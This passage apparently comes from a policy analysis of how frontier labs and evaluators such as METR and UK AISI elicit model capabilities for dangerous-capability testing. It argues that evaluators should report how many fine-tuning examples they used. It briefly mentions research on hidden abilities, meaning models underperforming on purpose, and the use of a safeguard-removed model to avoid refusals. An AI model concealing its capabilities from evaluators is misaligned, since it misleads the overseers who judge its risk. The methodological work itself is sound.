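Under the framework, any single round of elicitation counts as a lower bound. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats this and adds safety margins. It says OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence, because the company couldn't rule it out. Such a policy reduces the harm from a small test set, since an inconclusive result leads to more caution.

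Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says AI is developing too fast for the company to specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks for strong arguments about risk instead of a fixed test procedure. For the Mythos 5.1 tests most affected by refusals, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. Removing safeguards deals with refusals, but it isn't the same as training the model on worked examples of the tasks.

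The example protocol in METR's guide to testing autonomous abilities calls for at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. Evaluators improve the model's performance on a development set and then measure it on separate test tasks, where they fix only superficial failures. METR warns that wrongly classing a failure as superficial can make the score too high.

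*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists these techniques: prompts, tools, choosing among several answers, and software that guides one or more copies of the model. Fine-tuning is not on the list, although the institute's own researchers used it in the exercise on hidden abilities. The protocol also calls for a baseline, a pilot study, protection against leaked test data, and attention to differences between training and test tasks, all of which matter for fine-tuning. Separately, UK AISI gives fine-tuning for a specific field and the release of a fine-tuning service as reasons to test a model again.

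None of these documents specifies how many demonstrations to use for elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum asks for proper elicitation and for analysis that accounts for statistical uncertainty, but it doesn't specify a size for the training set or the test set. Two evaluators could both follow the guidance, one training on five examples and the other on 500, and report very different scores for the same model. Readers can interpret such a score only if the evaluator reports how many examples were used for training, for choosing settings and for the final test.
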